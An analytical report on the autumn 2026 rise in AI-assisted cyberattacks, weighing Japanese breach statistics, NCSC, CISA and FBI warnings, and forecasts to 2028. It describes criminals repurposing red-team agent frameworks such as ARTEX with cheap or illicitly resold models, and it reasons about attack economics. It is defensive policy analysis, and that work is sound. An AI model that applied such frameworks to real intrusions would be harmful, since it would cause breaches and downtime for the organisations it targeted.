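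Some of the 830 reports probably describe the same break-in. The commission notes that when a company hands its data to a contractor, both may report a single event. One break-in at a web-shop provider with 200 clients could therefore produce 201 reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), from Nippon.com, suggests that breaches through contractors have become more common. But duplicates would explain the whole jump only if they made up about 650 of the 830 reports, on top of any already in the earlier months.

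The figures are also preliminary. In 24% of the October reports, the number of people affected by the leak was still unknown, compared with 3% in April. The commission files each report under the month it arrived, so an August break-in that a company discovered and reported in October counts toward October.

A change in reporting habits is a weaker explanation. The government didn't promise emergency measures until 30 October, two weeks after the count ended, so that promise can't have prompted the extra reports. There were also 22 very large leaks in 16 days, compared with 19 in the previous six months, and companies are less likely to overlook or hide leaks of that size. The 22 could still include duplicates if several clients of one contractor each reported a large leak.

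Another count also shows a rise, but a smaller one. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) reports 193 incidents in October, up 138% from September. That is a 2.4-fold increase, compared with a fivefold increase in the commission's daily rate.

There is much less evidence that AI caused the rise. *Double Trouble* (2026), also from Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but the commission's table has no column for AI use. The best-documented AI-driven operation against Japan that month, which used 44 agents, probed at least 16 Japanese organisations. Even if it had broken into all 16, they would make up only about 2% of the reports.

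### "A marked rise"

On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), describes incidents in several sectors. Some caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold for further work by agents or people, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

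The NCSC attributes the rise to cost and convenience. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are reusing frameworks made for red teams, the specialists whom organisations hire to test their defences by attacking them. They combine these frameworks with cheap open models, or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. The NCSC named six frameworks, of which ARTEX was the most prominent. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents used tools that a typical attacker already had. But agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures at once and cost little to run.

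Lower costs can lead to more attacks even if attackers gain no new abilities. Suppose one small company in 200 has an open weakness worth $20,000 to a criminal, so that trying a company is worth $100 on average. If a person's time costs $300 per company, attacking small companies loses money. If an AI agent costs $20 per company, the criminal has a reason to try all 200. The group that attacked the kitchen company chose it because stopping production would be expensive, but with costs this low, it might attack companies without selecting them first.

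The NCSC's statement of 24 November and the review published three weeks earlier can both be true, even though experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the patches at the time of the review. AI-assisted attacks may have risen steeply from a low level while the total number of attacks grew much less, partly because criminals who were already active switched to AI tools. The NCSC also describes the frameworks as noisy and easy to detect. If attackers moved from quiet manual methods to noisy agents, defenders would notice more attacks even if the number stayed the same.

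US officials have reported the same kind of attack. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in early December that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure operators. On 5 December, the FBI warned that campaigns had been under way since at least October against several infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. Skinner notes that the FBI called the campaigns "SI-enabled", for "super intelligence", because a presidential order prescribes that term in place of AI. The term therefore doesn't mean that the FBI thinks attackers have superhuman systems.

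ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) notes that the FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents, and that people still choose the targets. It also reports that internet scans up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed control panels for the ARTEX framework, about 90% of them first seen after its removal from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. Some panels belong to researchers and red teams, so the total is a rough measure of ARTEX's spread, not a count of attackers. Still, the removal didn't stop people from using the tool.

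The British and American warnings make it very likely that AI-assisted attacks increased in the autumn. The warnings are not fully independent, because the agencies share intelligence and are watching some of the same frameworks. Japan's figures show that breaches increased there, but nobody has yet counted how many of them involved AI.

### The forecast to 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) is a separate assessment of the threat up to 2028. NCSC assessments draw partly on classified intelligence, which outsiders can't check. They express probability in fixed terms from a yardstick shared by British intelligence analysts, where "likely" means 55 to 75%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%.

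| NCSC judgement for the period to 2028 | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | Likely | 55–75% |

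The first two judgements come from the annual review. The third comes from Horne's June lecture (RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*), before the rise that the NCSC reported in November. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, adds that AI is "unlikely" to fundamentally change attackers' goals but "highly likely" to make their attacks faster, more efficient and larger in scale.

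These judgements give little idea of how many attacks to expect. A single ransomware attack would make the first one correct, and attackers already use AI to write malware. The same problem applies to the NCSC's earlier judgement, in 2024, that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume of attacks over the next two years, because any increase, however small, would make it correct.

The NCSC's tone became more urgent after AISI announced the Zero Energy results on 1 December. The title of Peter Haigh's post for the NCSC says that the step change "demands a response". But the models that beat Zero Energy can't account for the autumn's attacks, which relied on ordinary weaknesses and often on cheap open models. The results are more relevant to what attackers may be able to do once models that strong are openly available, which the NCSC expects during 2027.

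### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

In *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. For example, an attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender may need permission to switch off a system that the sales department depends on.

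Chismon wants a person to be accountable for each risky action, because a defensive mistake can stop the business. He suggests judging the risk by how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether anyone can undo it. By this standard, summarising threat reports for analysts is a safe use of AI, but automatically changing a firewall may not be. He thinks autonomous defence isn't yet reliable and that it's too risky for organisations to wait for it.

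However, the NCSC also argues in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the network, can put sensors in it, can change it and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. An intruder has to learn about all of this from inside the network. Defenders can also search their own source code for flaws before attackers see it, and fix a flaw for every user with a single patch.

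The effect of this faster searching depends on how many of the flaws defenders fix. Suppose a program contains many hidden flaws and an attacker's AI finds ten of them at random. If the developers have already fixed half of all the flaws, the chance that at least one of the attacker's ten still works is 99.9%. If they have fixed 90%, the chance is 65%, and at 99% it falls to 10%. The early patches would therefore help defenders much less than the last few. In practice, the early patches probably help more than this, because similar models tend to find the same flaws first.

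The calculation also assumes that everybody installs the patches, which is the weakest part of the case for defenders. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, as exploit_agent did, so releasing a patch increases the risk to companies that install it late. The NCSC found that even state-sponsored hackers often got in through flaws that already had patches. For large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services.

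The two positions are compatible if they describe different periods. Chismon expects attackers to gain more in the short term, and the review says that defenders will keep their advantage only with investment and clear direction. The British government is spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, and £70 million on a centre that will search for weaknesses across the economy. Futurescot describes a plan in which "red" agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents contain live attacks. For now, Chismon's argument fits the evidence better, because attackers are already using agents in real intrusions and Cyber Shield is only beginning.

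### Figures that would settle it

The number of break-ins equals the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. If attempts rise from 1,000 to 5,000 a month and the success rate falls from 2% to 0.4%, there are still 20 break-ins a month. In that case, attackers would be using AI heavily and defenders would be keeping up. Most published figures don't separate the number of attempts from the success rate.

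Researchers can measure attempted attacks by leaving decoy machines online to record them. Counts from a fixed set of decoys don't depend on whether companies notice or report attacks, and researchers can search recordings from 2025 for the signs of AI use known today. To measure successful attacks, governments need to count each break-in once, by the date it began, and have investigators assess AI use in a random sample.

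Comparing organisations by how quickly they install patches would then distinguish between the explanations. If break-ins rise only among companies that patch late, the NCSC is right that basic security still works, and AI mainly increases the risk for those that delay. If break-ins also rise among companies that patch within days, attackers have gained a more serious advantage. As the government introduces Cyber Shield, it could measure how much the agents help by connecting organisations in random order and comparing break-ins at those already connected with break-ins at those still waiting.
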